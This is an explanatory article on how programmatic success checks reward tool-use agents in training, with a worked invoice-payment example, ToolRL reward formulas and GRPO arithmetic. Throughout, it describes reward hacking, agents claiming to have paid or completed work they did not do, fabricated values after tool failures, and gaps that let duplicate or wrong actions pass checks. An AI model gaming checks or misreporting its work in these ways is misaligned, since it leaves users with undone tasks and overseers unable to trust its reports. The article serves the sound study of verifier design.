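# Programmatic success checks as rewards for tool-use agents, and how agents learn to pass them without doing the task

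## What a tool-use agent does and what a success check can see

A language model agent is a program in which a large language model, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, pursues a goal over several steps. At each step the model chooses an action and reads the result. A tool-use agent acts through tools, which are software functions that do things like search a customer file, book a flight or send money. Developers train many of these agents by having them attempt a task many times. A program decides which attempts succeeded, and training makes the behaviour in those attempts more likely. If the program accepts an attempt that left the task undone, training can make that behaviour more likely too.

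A user might write to an agent, "Please pay invoice 308 and tell me when it's done." The invoice is for $1,240, payable to account 55-201 on 14 March. The agent has one tool for opening invoices and another, `send_payment(account, amount, date)`, for paying them. To make the payment, the model writes a tool call, a structured request that names a function and supplies its arguments, here `send_payment("55-201", 1240, "14 March")`. Software around the model runs the function and returns a result, perhaps "payment accepted", and the model then tells the user that it has paid the invoice. One complete attempt, with all its tool calls, tool results and the final reply, is a rollout. The outcome is what the user wanted to be true when the agent stops: one payment of $1,240 to the right account on the right date, no other change to the company's money, and a truthful confirmation.

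The agent learns about the bank account only through tool results. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a widely used benchmark, separates the agent from the data in the same way. A language model plays a customer of a shop or an airline, and the agent talks to this customer and calls tools. A database records the orders and reservations, and neither the customer nor the agent can see it directly.

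A check is a program that reads a rollout, or what the rollout left behind, and returns pass, fail or a score. Many papers call it a verifier. A careful accountant could judge one invoice rollout at least as well as a check, but training produces far too many rollouts for people to judge. The dataset behind one tool-use model, *Davinci-Tool* (2026), holds 30,395 program-verified rollouts, with calls to 2,260 differently named tools. In *Beyond Next-Token Prediction*, Vissa, Mane and colleagues (2026) trained small models to operate imitations of Jira and Confluence, two office programs for tracking work and sharing documents, and scored between 4 and 16 rollouts for each request in a training batch. Their checks ran in under a second without a person or a second model, and always gave the same list of tool calls the same score, so anyone can rescore an old rollout.

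A language model can also act as judge, but it costs more to run and has weaknesses of its own. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of checks and their errors, mentions model judges that approve an answer consisting of a single colon. It also notes a widespread assumption that program checks are hard to game. Yao and colleagues were more cautious, warning that a pass might be necessary but not sufficient for success. They wrote each task slowly and carefully so that grading would be fast. More recent projects also reduce the work of writing tasks. In *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (2026), a language model writes each task and its success check.

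### Five things a check can read

A check can use only the information its developer gives it. *Veritas* (2026), a system that writes checks automatically, calls this information the evidence. On τ²-bench, an extension of τ-bench, the check receives the list of messages and the database before and after the rollout, and a check that needs anything else cannot run. For the invoice task, the evidence can come from five places: the format of the output, the tool calls, the text of the reply, the status message that a tool returns, and the final state of the accounts.

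A format check tests only whether the model produced a well-formed tool call, with a function that exists, all three arguments present, and a number where one is required. An agent still passes if it misreads the invoice and sends $12,400, or if it pays the wrong supplier. Vissa and colleagues include format in a larger score, subtracting points for malformed requests and calls to nonexistent tools.

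A call-matching check compares the agent's tool calls with a reference list by name, argument names and argument values. Suppose the agent makes exactly the payment call on the list, but the bank refuses it because the account holds too little money. Even if the agent does not try again and tells the user that all is well, the check passes because every value matches. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026), a set of 555 business tasks in areas such as retail, travel and payments, prevents this by matching only calls that the tool executed successfully. A looser check, in one of the scenarios of Vissa and colleagues, added a quarter of the maximum score for every tool call and deducted nothing for unnecessary ones. One rollout called the same function nine times and still received full marks.

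A reply-text check looks for a required word, number or phrase in what the agent tells the user. For the invoice, it might require "paid" and "1,240". An agent that never calls `send_payment` and writes "I have paid the $1,240 invoice" passes. An agent that writes "I could not get the $1,240 invoice paid" also passes, because the program compares characters, not meaning. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) includes this negation problem in a checklist for benchmark designers, along with the problem of agents that pass by listing every possible answer.

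Agents falsely report success often enough to matter for success checks. In *Failure-Transparent Agents*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave six models tasks in which a required tool had already failed. Human annotators found that 22.8% of replies under the baseline instructions still reported success. Instructing the models to be transparent lowered the figure to 9.3%, and a structured format that tied claims to evidence lowered it to 0.8%. Banerjee and colleagues measured how far such replies can mislead a grader. They used a language model to judge the replies, which is a subtler method than a word search. Even so, for four agents, the success rate based on the reply alone was 10.5 to 11 percentage points higher than the rate based on all the study's checks combined.

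Some checks rely on the status message that a tool returns. If `send_payment` returns "payment accepted", the invoice rollout passes. But a bank may accept a request and reject the transfer an hour later, and a simulated bank may contain no code for moving money. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes a similar problem in MedAgentBench, where agents work on simulated patient records. When an agent asks to add or change a record, the tool returns "POST request accepted and executed successfully", although no code in the benchmark performs the write. The MedAgentBench paper documents this simplification, but nothing the agent reads mentions it, and the grader uses the message as its evidence. The grader doesn't read the changed record back on any of the 150 tasks that call for a change. The published success rates on those tasks, which run up to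 71.33%, therefore measure whether the agent sent a request with the right contents.

A final-state check inspects the database, files or application after the rollout, regardless of the steps the agent took. It would catch every failure of the invoice task described so far, because in each one the ledger lacks the right payment. τ-bench compares the whole final database with the single correct one and also checks the reply for required figures.

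A final-state check can look at much less than that. Suppose it tests whether the ledger contains a payment of $1,240 to account 55-201 on 14 March. The agent sends the payment, the connection drops before the bank's response arrives, and the agent sends it again. The ledger now contains two payments. The check passes because it only requires one matching payment, but the company has paid $1,240 too much.

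This gap exists in a benchmark that researchers also use for training. Abrich (2026), in *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, examined a task from AppWorld, a collection of simulated everyday apps, in which the agent must request money from each coworker who has not yet paid for a work dinner. The correct solution sends three requests. Abrich sent the last one twice, and the tests still passed. The tests check which tables changed, confirm that older requests are intact, and use the receiver to match each new request to an expected share. The duplicate therefore matches the same share as the original, and no test counts the new requests. Abrich describes the omission using two terms from program specification, the postcondition, which lists what must have changed, and the frame condition, which requires everything else to stay the same. In AppWorld's own baseline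 runs, agents issued the same payment request twice in 29 failed rollouts.

Whether a check catches an error can depend on which part of the state it includes, as in a rollout that Banerjee and colleagues recorded with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. The task was a $15.50 checkout that should have earned the customer 155 loyalty points. The agent completed it correctly and said so. When the simulated customer pressed for timestamps that the tools had not supplied, the agent wrongly said its earlier results were fabricated, and later ran the entire checkout again. The checks on tool calls, arguments, order and reply all passed. Only the loyalty balance, which was 310 instead of 155, revealed the second transaction.

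Even a complete comparison of databases doesn't show whether the agent followed the rules along the way. In τ-bench, an agent can violate the shop's policy by returning an order without the customer's explicit consent and still leave the right records. The invoice agent might pay the correct sum without an approval that the company requires. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5 judge the τ-bench rollouts of three models, and found violations in 27 to 78% of the reported successes, including false statements of policy and claims of actions that the agent had never taken. These figures are rough because they rely on a model's judgement.

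### False passes, false rejections and gaming

All these invoice rollouts are false passes, meaning that the check accepts them although the agent did not achieve the outcome. In a false rejection, the agent achieved the outcome but the check rejects the rollout. Papers usually call these errors "false positives" and "false negatives". *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) defines a false pass as an attempt c with A(c) = 1 and T(c) = 0, where A(c) = 1 if the check accepts c and T(c) = 1 if c is truly correct. The false-pass rate is the fraction of incorrect rollouts that the check accepts, and the false-rejection rate is the fraction of correct rollouts that it rejects. Neither rate gives the share of passes that are false, because that also depends on how often the agent succeeds.

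Rigid comparison produces many false rejections. The agent may write the date as "03-14" where the reference list has "14 March". In Vissa and colleagues' imitation of Jira, the check expected an ID as an integer while the tool's documentation required text, and the smaller of two models lost a bonus for following the documentation. A check can also reject a good rollout because it inspects the ledger before the bank has posted the payment. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) describes checks that run after each tool call and can return a third result, "unknown", in this situation.

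It is often unclear from the log why a rollout passed. The agent may have made an honest mistake that the check missed. For example, the agent that paid twice after a dropped connection was trying to pay once. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) found that agents whose tools had failed stated a value they did not have, or invented a reason for withholding one, in 10 to 25% of cases. The rate depended almost entirely on whether the tool's response signalled the failure, and agents that received a clear signal reported the failure honestly.

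A lucky pass is different because the outcome may be good. An agent might never open invoice 308, copy the account, amount and day of the month from the previous invoice, and be right because the supplier charges the same every month. *AgentLens* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) classed 10.7% of 1,136 passing rollouts by software-repair agents as lucky. These agents had retried blindly, gone round in circles or skipped verification, but their repairs still passed the tests.

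An agent can also get a false pass by luck. In the study that produced their checklist, Zhu and colleagues found that an agent returning only empty responses passes 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks. Some customers ask for things the airline's rules forbid, so the database should stay unchanged, and the agent gets credit for a refusal it never worked out or explained. Agents may also pass from memory. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) reports on tasks that lacked tools the agent needed. In 91 of 100 passing rollouts the researchers inspected, the agent gave its final answer without calling any required tool, perhaps because its training data already contained the answer.

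Gaming the check, also called reward hacking, is behaviour that training or selection favours because it passes the check, even though the agent fails to achieve the outcome. Suppose a developer trains the invoice agent with only the reply-text check. In a few early rollouts, the agent skips the payment but still writes "paid". These rollouts earn full reward more reliably than those that attempt the payment, because the bank might return an error. Training makes them more frequent, and the agent may end up paying no invoices. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* points out that repeated reward is enough to cause this, even if the agent has no plan and never sees the check's code. Researchers disagree about what else the term should cover, such as an agent that has finished training and takes a shortcut when a test offers one.

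The pattern is older than language model agents. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on the score of CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course and not for progress around it. The agent circled in a lagoon, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared, and scored on average 20% more than human players without finishing the race.

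Not every false pass leads to gaming. Gupta and Joshi separate random errors, which occur regardless of what the rollout contains, from systematic ones, which depend on some feature such as a keyword. A model can learn to produce the keyword, but it cannot learn to cause a random error. Even a systematic false pass may not be exploited if it earns no more reward than doing the task correctly. Abrich notes that in AppWorld, a rollout with a duplicate payment request earns the same reward as the correct rollout, so training would neither push an agent towards sending duplicates nor stop one that already does. To show gaming, a researcher therefore has to compare rollouts from before and after training, or from agents trained against different checks, and find that false passes have become more common.

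## How a check's verdict becomes a reward or a choice

Developers use a check's result in two main ways. In reinforcement learning, the result becomes a reward, a number that determines how much more or less likely training makes the behaviour in a rollout. In filtering and best-of-n selection, the result determines which rollouts the developer keeps. Both methods compare rollouts with each other or with a threshold, so a rollout that failed the task can still be reinforced or kept.

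### A reward for matching the reference call

*ToolRL* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2025) introduced a call-matching reward that many researchers have reused. It splits longer tasks into steps, so each training example covers one step and has the earlier conversation in its prompt. An example made from the invoice task might begin after the agent has opened invoice 308, and its reference list would contain one call, `send_payment("55-201", 1240, "14 March")`.

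The reward is the sum of a format term and a correctness term. The format term is 1 if the output contains every required part in the right order, and 0 otherwise. The correctness term starts from a matching score with three components:

- **Tool names:** the number of names that appear both in the agent's calls and on the reference list, divided by the number that appear in either. The most this can add is 1.
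- **Argument names:** the same fraction, worked out for each reference call and the agent's call that the program pairs with it. The most this can add is 1 per reference call.
- **Argument values:** one point for each argument of a reference call whose value the agent reproduced exactly.

If there are several calls, the program pairs them in whatever way gives the highest total. The maximum score is 1, plus the number of reference calls, plus the number of arguments in those calls. The program then rescales the score:

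correctness = 6 × score / maximum − 3

Correctness therefore ranges from −3 to 3, and the total reward from −3 to 4. Qian and colleagues gave correctness a wider range than formatting because a model might otherwise earn reward for good formatting without learning the task.

For the invoice, the maximum score is 1 + 1 + 3 = 5. The reference call scores 5 and earns the full reward of 4. Suppose the agent instead sends $1,240 on 14 March to account 55-210, which belongs to a stranger. It gets the point for the tool name, the point for the argument names and two of the three points for values. A score of 4 gives 6 × 4/5 − 3 = 1.8 for correctness, and the format point brings the reward to 2.8. The agent loses only 1.2 points on a scale from −3 to 4, even though the supplier hasn't been paid.

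An agent can earn just as much by calling the wrong tool. Suppose it also has `request_payment(account, amount, date)`, which bills the account holder. If the agent calls this tool with the three correct values, it loses the point for the tool name but keeps the other four. An agent that bills the supplier for $1,240 therefore earns the same 2.8 as one that pays a stranger. This follows from the formula as Qian and colleagues printed it. *ToolSample* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) restates the reward and adds the condition that arguments count only if the tool name is right. Under that version, an agent that bills the supplier earns −2.

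The printed formula also does not penalize some repetition. An output that makes the correct payment twice earns the full 4, because the set of tool names is unchanged and only the best match for the reference call counts. Reopening the invoice alongside a single correct payment is harmless, but it halves the tool-name score and lowers the reward to 3.4. Like other checks that only match calls, the formula also gives full marks to a correct payment call that the bank refuses.

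Researchers were still using the formula in 2026. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) reprinted it and trained models with it in *GDPO*, a paper from Nvidia. *SAW* (2026), a paper about weighting several rewards during training, also reprints it. In *Teacher-Guided Tool Learning for Small Language Models via Bidirectional KL Constraints* (October 2026), Gao, Luo and colleagues trained on the ToolRL examples with a format term and a correctness term that compares tool names, argument names and values.

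Other researchers have kept the idea but changed the weights. *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) keeps the range from −3 to 4 but gives argument values half of the correctness weight, and it credits arguments only when the tool name matches. *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?* (Laskar, Fu and TN, 2026) gives format a weight of 0.2, the tool name 0.3 and the arguments 0.5, and it penalises extra arguments. When comparing values, its program treats a number written as text as equal to the number, which prevents some false rejections.

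### From four rewards to one update

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a 2024 training method that Hu and colleagues describe as widely used for reasoning models. It grades each rollout against other rollouts on the same task. It does not use a second model to predict how much reward to expect, as some older methods do.

The model first attempts the same task several times. It chooses each token, a word or piece of a word, partly at random, so the attempts differ. Qian and colleagues sampled four attempts per example and went through 4,000 examples 15 times, which comes to more than 200,000 rollouts for a program to score. Four attempts at the invoice step might look like this:

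| Rollout | Matching score (out of 5) | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right tool, wrong account | 4 | 2.8 | +1.09 |
| Right tool, wrong account and amount | 3 | 1.6 | +0.53 |
| Right tool, all three values wrong | 2 | 0.4 | −0.02 |
| Clarifying question, no tool call | 0 | −3 | −1.59 |

The question earns no format point because the reference output contains a tool call.

The program then averages the four rewards, which gives 0.45. It also computes their standard deviation, the square root of the mean squared distance from the average, which is about 2.17. A rollout's advantage is its reward minus the average, divided by the standard deviation. For the payment to the wrong account, that is (2.8 − 0.45) / 2.17, or about +1.09. Some programs divide the sum of the squares by n − 1 (here 3) instead of n, as a worked example by Liu, Dong and colleagues implies. The standard deviation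 is then 2.5, and the advantages shrink to +0.94 for the wrong account and −1.38 for the question, but their order stays the same.

The last step updates the model. For each token in a rollout, the program divides the token's probability under the updated model by its probability under the model that generated it. Training increases this ratio multiplied by the advantage, so tokens become more likely in rollouts with positive advantages and less likely in rollouts with negative ones. A limit called clipping removes the incentive to move the ratio far from 1 in a single update. If the limit is 0.2, for example, raising a token's probability by more than 20% brings no further gain.

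None of the four rollouts paid the invoice, yet the update makes the payment to a stranger more likely and the clarifying question much less likely. The question may well have been the best of the four, since it moved no money and the user could have answered it. As Gao and colleagues point out, all the tokens in a rollout share one advantage, so the digits of the wrong account number get the same +1.09 as the correct amount.

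The −3 in the formula has no effect under GRPO, even as a penalty for failure. It is the same for every rollout, so subtracting the average removes it. The rollout that asks a question does badly only because the other three resemble the reference call and it doesn't. The factor of 6 matters only relative to the format point. If all the rollouts have the same format score, dividing by the standard deviation cancels the 6 too.

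The reward encourages paying the wrong account while the agent is bad at the task and discourages it once the agent is good. Suppose a correct payment replaces the second rollout in the table, so that the rewards are 4, 2.8, 0.4 and −3. The payment to the wrong account still has an advantage of +0.65. In a group with three correct payments and one to the wrong account, its advantage is −1.73.

An agent can also get stuck at a partial score. If it always copies the account number from an older invoice but gets everything else right, all four rollouts earn 2.8, all four advantages are zero, and the task no longer changes the model. Feng and colleagues plotted rewards during ToolRL training and found that, for many examples, the variation between rollouts fell towards zero in the middle and late stages. Zero variation can mean that the agent has mastered an example or that it makes the same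 mistake every time. Only the average reward can distinguish the two cases, provided the check detects the mistake.

Dividing by the standard deviation also discards information about how far apart the rewards are. Liu, Dong and colleagues show this with two rollouts and two yes-or-no rewards. A group with totals of 0 and 1 gets the same advantages as a group with totals of 0 and 2, although the better rollout in the second group met both requirements. In the invoice example, a payment with one wrong value would beat a payment with two wrong values by as much as a correct payment beats a question.

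They fix this by normalising each reward separately before adding the results. In five training runs on the ToolRL examples with a model of 1.5 billion parameters, this raised average accuracy on a tool-calling benchmark from 30.2% to 32.8%. They also tried standard GRPO without the division. The correctness reward still rose, but the model never learned the output format, and 0% of its benchmark answers were correctly formatted. The way rewards are normalised and combined before the update can therefore determine which parts of a reward a model learns.

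Many versions of GRPO include a KL penalty for moving away from the original model. Laskar and colleagues used a small one, while Qian and colleagues removed it so that the model could adapt more freely to their format and reward. When the reward is wrong, removing the penalty also removes one of the few limits on how far the model changes to fit that reward.

### Filtering and best-of-n selection

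In filtering, the developer samples rollouts, discards those that the check rejects, and fine-tunes a model to imitate the rest. The rollouts may come from the model itself or from a stronger one, called a teacher. Fine-tuning raises the probability of each token that the agent wrote in the remaining rollouts, regardless of how they passed the check. Filtering has no equivalent of a negative advantage, so rejected rollouts have no influence on the model.

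*HyperTool* (Du, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses filtering to teach models to write short programs that call several tools at once. A teacher model attempts tasks with real tools. If one of its programs crashes, the system prompts for a repair and checks that the new version still performs the same type of operation on the same resource, so the teacher can't get past an error by doing something else. The system also forbids programs that return only a status message.

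Fixed rules then remove every rollout with malformed code, a missing tool call, a tool error or a failure that the teacher did not resolve. These checks show that the programs ran, but not that the answer is right, so Du and colleagues also use a language model as a judge. It reads each remaining rollout several times and decides by majority vote whether the tool results support the answer and whether the answer meets all the task's conditions. The model in training then learns to reproduce the teacher's reasoning and code, but not the tool results, which came from outside.

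On the four invoice rollouts, rules like these would do almost the opposite of what the company wants. They would drop the harmless question because it contains no tool call, and keep all three wrong payments if the bank accepted them, because the calls are well formed and nothing failed. The judge would have to detect that the account in the payment differs from the one on the invoice.

A developer could instead filter rollouts by their ToolRL reward, which requires choosing a threshold. If the threshold is 4, none of the four rollouts passes, so the model has nothing to imitate. If it is 2.5, only the rollout that pays the wrong account passes, and the model learns to copy that error.

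Best-of-n selection doesn't change the model. The developer samples n rollouts, runs the check on each, and keeps one that passes or the one with the highest score. Of the four invoice rollouts, the one that paid the wrong account has the highest score. The developer can give the chosen rollout to the user or add it to a fine-tuning dataset, in which case the selection is a form of filtering.

Selection is harder when rollouts have real effects. An agent can't send four real payments and keep the best one. The rollouts have to run on copies of the company's systems, or stop before the payment so that the developer can choose among the proposed calls. A call-matching check is also little use for a new user request, because nobody has written the reference call. Selection for live users has to rely on other evidence, such as the format, the tool's messages or the state of a test copy. Sampling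 more rollouts makes it more likely that at least one succeeds, but also that the check accepts a failed one, so the benefit depends on how often the check is wrong.

Scores can also determine which tasks a model trains on. Feng and colleagues set a task's advantages to zero when all its rollouts earn the full reward of 4. They do the same when the rewards are low and hardly vary, either between rollouts or over training. In *MATCH*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) estimate a task's difficulty as 1 minus its smoothed average reward, and train on tasks near the average difficulty and some of the hardest.

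Both methods save computing time by skipping tasks that the agent has mastered, but they cannot distinguish these from tasks that the agent always passes without doing them correctly. An agent that pays the invoice twice in every rollout would earn the full reward each time under the printed ToolRL formula, so a scheduler of this kind would skip the task.

### All or nothing, or credit for resemblance

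An all-or-nothing reward would give no credit for paying the wrong account. Laskar and colleagues describe one such reward, used to train Nemotron-Tool-N1 in 2025, which requires both a valid reasoning format and a correct tool call. All four invoice rollouts would get a reward of zero, so all four advantages would be zero. This would avoid teaching the model to pay the wrong account, but the model would learn nothing from the group.

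This is the problem of sparse reward, and it is worst for weak models and hard tasks. If an agent succeeds in 2% of its attempts, a group of four rollouts contains at least one success only about 8% of the time, and a group of eight about 15% of the time. The other groups use computing time but leave the model unchanged. Qian and colleagues compared their reward with three coarser versions. The coarsest gives credit only if all the calls match the reference list exactly. The coarser the version, the harder it was for the model to raise its reward during training, and the original version generally led to better benchmark results.

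When a group contains a success, the all-or-nothing reward distinguishes it from the failures but doesn't rank the failures. With one correct payment among four rollouts, the correct one gets an advantage of +1.73 and each of the others gets −0.58, whether it paid a stranger or asked a clarifying question.

Partial credit gives the model something to learn from nearly every group. An agent that picks the right tool and gets two of three values right has learned something useful, and later training can fix the third. But the score measures how closely a call matches the reference call, which can be a poor guide to the call's consequences. In the ToolRL formula, a wrong account lowers the reward exactly as much as a wrong date, and lowers it less when the tool has more arguments. If `send_payment` took ten arguments instead of three, the maximum score would be 12, and a payment that was wrong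 only in the account would get a reward of 3.5 out of 4.

Liu, Yin and colleagues propose a compromise. They argue that correct arguments mean nothing under the wrong tool name, so their reward gives 0.4 for the right tool, another 0.3 if the argument names are also right, and a final 0.3 if all the values are right too. They add a small format term and a fixed penalty for leaving out a required call. Without the format term, the three approaches compare as follows, except that the ToolRL column shows the whole reward:

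| Rollout | ToolRL formula (−3 to 4) | Right tool name required first (up to 1) | All or nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact reference call | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Right tool, wrong account | 2.8 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Right tool, all three values wrong | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Wrong tool, right arguments | 2.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Clarifying question, no tool call | −3 | fixed penalty | 0 |

The compromise removes the credit for billing the supplier, but not for paying a stranger. It also makes the reward the same for one wrong value as for three. In the original group of four rollouts, the three payments, if all well formatted, would earn the same reward and each get an advantage of +0.58, while the rollout that asked a question would get −1.73. The size of the penalty doesn't affect these advantages, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels it.

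Whether an agent is rewarded for correctly making no tool call also depends on the training examples. Liu, Yin and colleagues leave out examples where the right response is to reply without a tool call, so their reinforcement learning never rewards an agent for making no call. Laskar and colleagues do reward a correct decision to make no call, but this has an effect only if the data contain such cases. Such cases made up 73% and 56% of two of the three public datasets they used, but the third, xLAM, had none.

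Feng and colleagues change the weights during training. They emphasise format first, then tool and argument names, and finally argument values, which they found the hardest part to learn. A weak model can still earn credit early, and a wrong account number loses more reward later. But the schedule only changes how much each part of the call is worth, and the reward still measures only format and resemblance to the reference call.

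## What calculation says about false passes

Suppose the invoice agent gets 5% of its attempts right, and its check passes 10% of the failed ones. Out of 1,000 attempts, 50 succeed and pass, and another 95 fail and pass anyway. A passing attempt is therefore right only 34.5% of the time, even though the check gives the correct verdict on more than 90% of attempts. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, and the check passes failures at rate f and never rejects a success, the chance that a passing attempt is right is

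p / (p + f(1 − p))

With f = 0.01 instead of 0.10, this rises to 84%. Sampling more attempts doesn't raise it, because the tenth passing attempt is as likely to be false as the first.

### The ceiling on selection

The fraction above is a ceiling on best-of-n selection. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for how selection approaches it. Let r be the probability that a single attempt passes, which is 14.5% for the invoice agent. If attempts are independent and the developer picks at random among those that pass, the chance of ending up with a correct one is the ceiling multiplied by 1 − (1 − r)^n, the chance that anything passes at all:

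| Attempts sampled | Correct payment chosen | False pass chosen | Nothing passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 9.5% | 85.5% |
| 4 | 16.1% | 30.5% | 53.4% |
| 16 | 31.7% | 60.2% | 8.2% |
| 64 | 34.5% | 65.5% | 0.0% |

Selection makes the agent almost seven times as likely to deliver a correct payment, and it increases the chance of a wrong one just as much. With 16 attempts, at least one is correct 56% of the time, but in nearly half of those cases the check's errors keep the agent from delivering a correct payment.

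False rejections matter less than false passes. They make the developer sample more, but they lower the ceiling only if the check also passes some failures. For example, an invoice check that rejected half of the correct payments would lower the ceiling from 34.5% to 20.8%.

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured how much repeated sampling can improve the accuracy of models that write short programs. They used the programming tasks in HumanEval and MBPP, which have a few tests each, and judged correctness with the much larger test suites of HumanEval+ and MBPP+. They sampled at least 200 programs per task from each model on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP. Among programs that passed the original tests, those from weaker models were more often wrong. For many of these models, even the passing programs were right less often than a single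 unchecked attempt by OpenAI's GPT-4o, so no amount of sampling could close the gap.

They also scored each outcome, with 1 point for a correct program, 0 for finding nothing, and a penalty for a false pass. When the penalty was 4 points, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they plotted, even with free computing. With a high enough penalty, it was best not to try at all. A passing attempt by the invoice agent is right 34.5% of the time and wrong 65.5% of the time, so the company should leave the invoice unpaid if a wrong payment costs it more than about 53% of what a correct one is worth.

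### Hard tasks and strong agents

An intermediate number of attempts works best because tasks differ in difficulty. Agents solve the easy tasks within a few attempts, so the tasks left are mostly hard ones, where a pass is more likely to be false. If all tasks were equally hard, extra attempts would either always help or always hurt, depending on how much harm a false pass does. Stroebl and colleagues found that the share of passes that were false rose steeply with the number of attempts for one Llama model and slowly for the Code Llama models, and they could not explain the difference.

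This affects filtering too. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), a study of models that train on their own mathematics solutions, calculates what share of passes are false at different pass rates. If a check passes 1% of wrong answers and a quarter of the attempts at a task pass, about 3% of those passes are false. If only one attempt in 64 passes, about 64% of the passes are false. So when a developer keeps sampling until every hard task has a passing rollout, the last examples added are the most likely to be false passes.

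An average success rate can hide this problem. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) reports a small model that solved 20.9% of school mathematics problems per attempt. Choosing among 32 attempts with a perfect check raised this to 77.2%. Randomly flipping 10% of the check's verdicts lowered the figure to 53.1%, and flipping 30% lowered it to 28.7%. If we used the average success rate in the ceiling formula, it would predict about 70% with 10% of verdicts flipped, well above the measured 53.1%. The prediction is too high because the formula holds for each problem separately, and on the hardest problems almost every pass is false.

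In the same experiment, a check that read only the format of the answer selected correct answers 21.3% of the time, hardly better than picking at random. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), a check that read only the final decision word could not separate faithful explanations from unfaithful ones, because both contained the right word. Its selection error was 0.504, about the same as a coin flip.

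The rate f also depends on the agent being checked. Iyengar reanalysed programs by 17 models on HumanEval and found that the original tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs by the weak model Vicuna-7B and 31% of those by GPT-4o. A strong model's mistakes are probably subtler, so a small test suite misses more of them. Weak models' passes can still be false more often, as has been found, because weak models make many more mistakes. If the weak model were right 10% of the time and the strong one 90%, these rates would make 12% of the weak model's passes false and 3% of the strong one's. But a developer who measures f on an old agent's rollouts can badly underestimate it for a better agent.

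Rerunning a programmatic check doesn't help, because it returns the same verdict every time. Language model judges vary more, but they often make the same mistakes. In Iyengar's data, a third of 11,015 wrong mathematics answers were each accepted by at least six of eight judges. Taking the majority of nine judge calls instead of a single call made almost no difference on those problems. On a set of hard science questions, where the judges' errors overlapped less, it improved results by as much as 4.8 percentage points.

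### Higher scores without better work

Selection raises the pass rate even when the individual attempts get no better. With one attempt, the invoice agent passes 14.5% of the time and succeeds 5% of the time, a gap of 9.5 points. With the best of 16 attempts and no further training, it passes 92% of the time and succeeds 32% of the time, a gap of about 60 points.

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, measured such a gap with a language model as the judge. A small model wrote 16 programs for each of 120 problems and judged them without seeing a reference solution or running any code. Hidden tests determined which programs were correct. For a single program, the judge's pass rate exceeded the true pass rate by 20 percentage points. When Zhou selected from all 16 programs those that the judge accepted, the gap grew to 58.8 points, while the share of correct programs rose only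 from 27% to 29%.

With a larger judge, the gap fell to 37.8 points. It fell further, to 22.7 points, when that judge had to write its own solution before looking at the candidate. The same requirement made the smallest judge slightly worse, because most of its own solutions were wrong. These judges assessed how plausible a program looked, so their error rates don't apply to program checks, but the same arithmetic does, as the invoice example shows.

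*On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026) offers some evidence on the other side. Its agents sampled several possible actions at each step, and a selector model chose one. A second model then reviewed all 2,300 passing attempts for reward hacking, such as editing the tests or copying the reference solution. It flagged only 17, and selection did not significantly increase the number in any setting. This is good evidence that selecting individual actions does not have to encourage cheating. However, the second model looked for exploits, so it would not have counted honest mistakes that the tests missed. The selector also chose actions by apparent progress, not by the result of the final check.

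### Training with a check that errs at random

Training can do better than selection if the check's errors are random. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what GRPO does in this case. They divide attempts into good and bad, and let b be the probability of a bad one. In the simplest version of their model, b changes over training at the rate

db/dt = −η × (J / σ) × b²(1 − b)²

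Here η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. J is the fraction of good attempts that pass minus the fraction of bad attempts that pass. A perfect check has J = 1, and a coin flip has J = 0. Gupta and Joshi note that the same factor appears in other analyses of training with noisy rewards.

Only the sign of J determines where training ends up. Bad attempts die out if J is positive, though more slowly when the check is noisier, and take over if J is negative. Rad and colleagues tested this by training a model with 3 billion parameters to write Python while artificially corrupting the rewards. Accuracy on new problems rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative.

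The invoice check has J = 1 − 0.10 = 0.9, so in this model the agent would eventually pay every invoice correctly. Selection with the same check never gets past 34.5%, because it relies on one verdict on one attempt, while training averages over many. Even if the agent often copies the account number from an old invoice, that mistake passes only one time in ten, while a correct payment passes every time, so the correct payment earns far more reward over many rollouts.

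The agent has to succeed occasionally. If b starts at exactly 1, the formula gives no change, because training has no correct attempts to reinforce.

### Training with a check that repeats its errors

Program checks rarely err at random. Suppose all 95 false passes in the earlier example come from the invoice agent writing "paid" without paying, and the check rejects every other failure. At the start, the check still passes 10% of failures and J is 0.9. But as training makes this habit more common, the share of failures that pass rises towards 100% and J falls towards zero. Rad and colleagues acknowledge that error rates may drift in this way, and that their formula then gives only the direction of learning at a given moment. Two checks with the same measured error rate can therefore produce opposite results, depending on whether the agent can repeat the errors.

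In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) analyse repeatable errors in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which trains an agent on the verdicts of a check. They divide the agent's possible responses into three groups, with total probabilities G, H and N: correct responses (G), false passes (H) and rejected responses (N). The pass rate is A = G + H, and the false share of passes is q = H / A. Training raises A, and the reward is the same whether the increase comes from G or from H.

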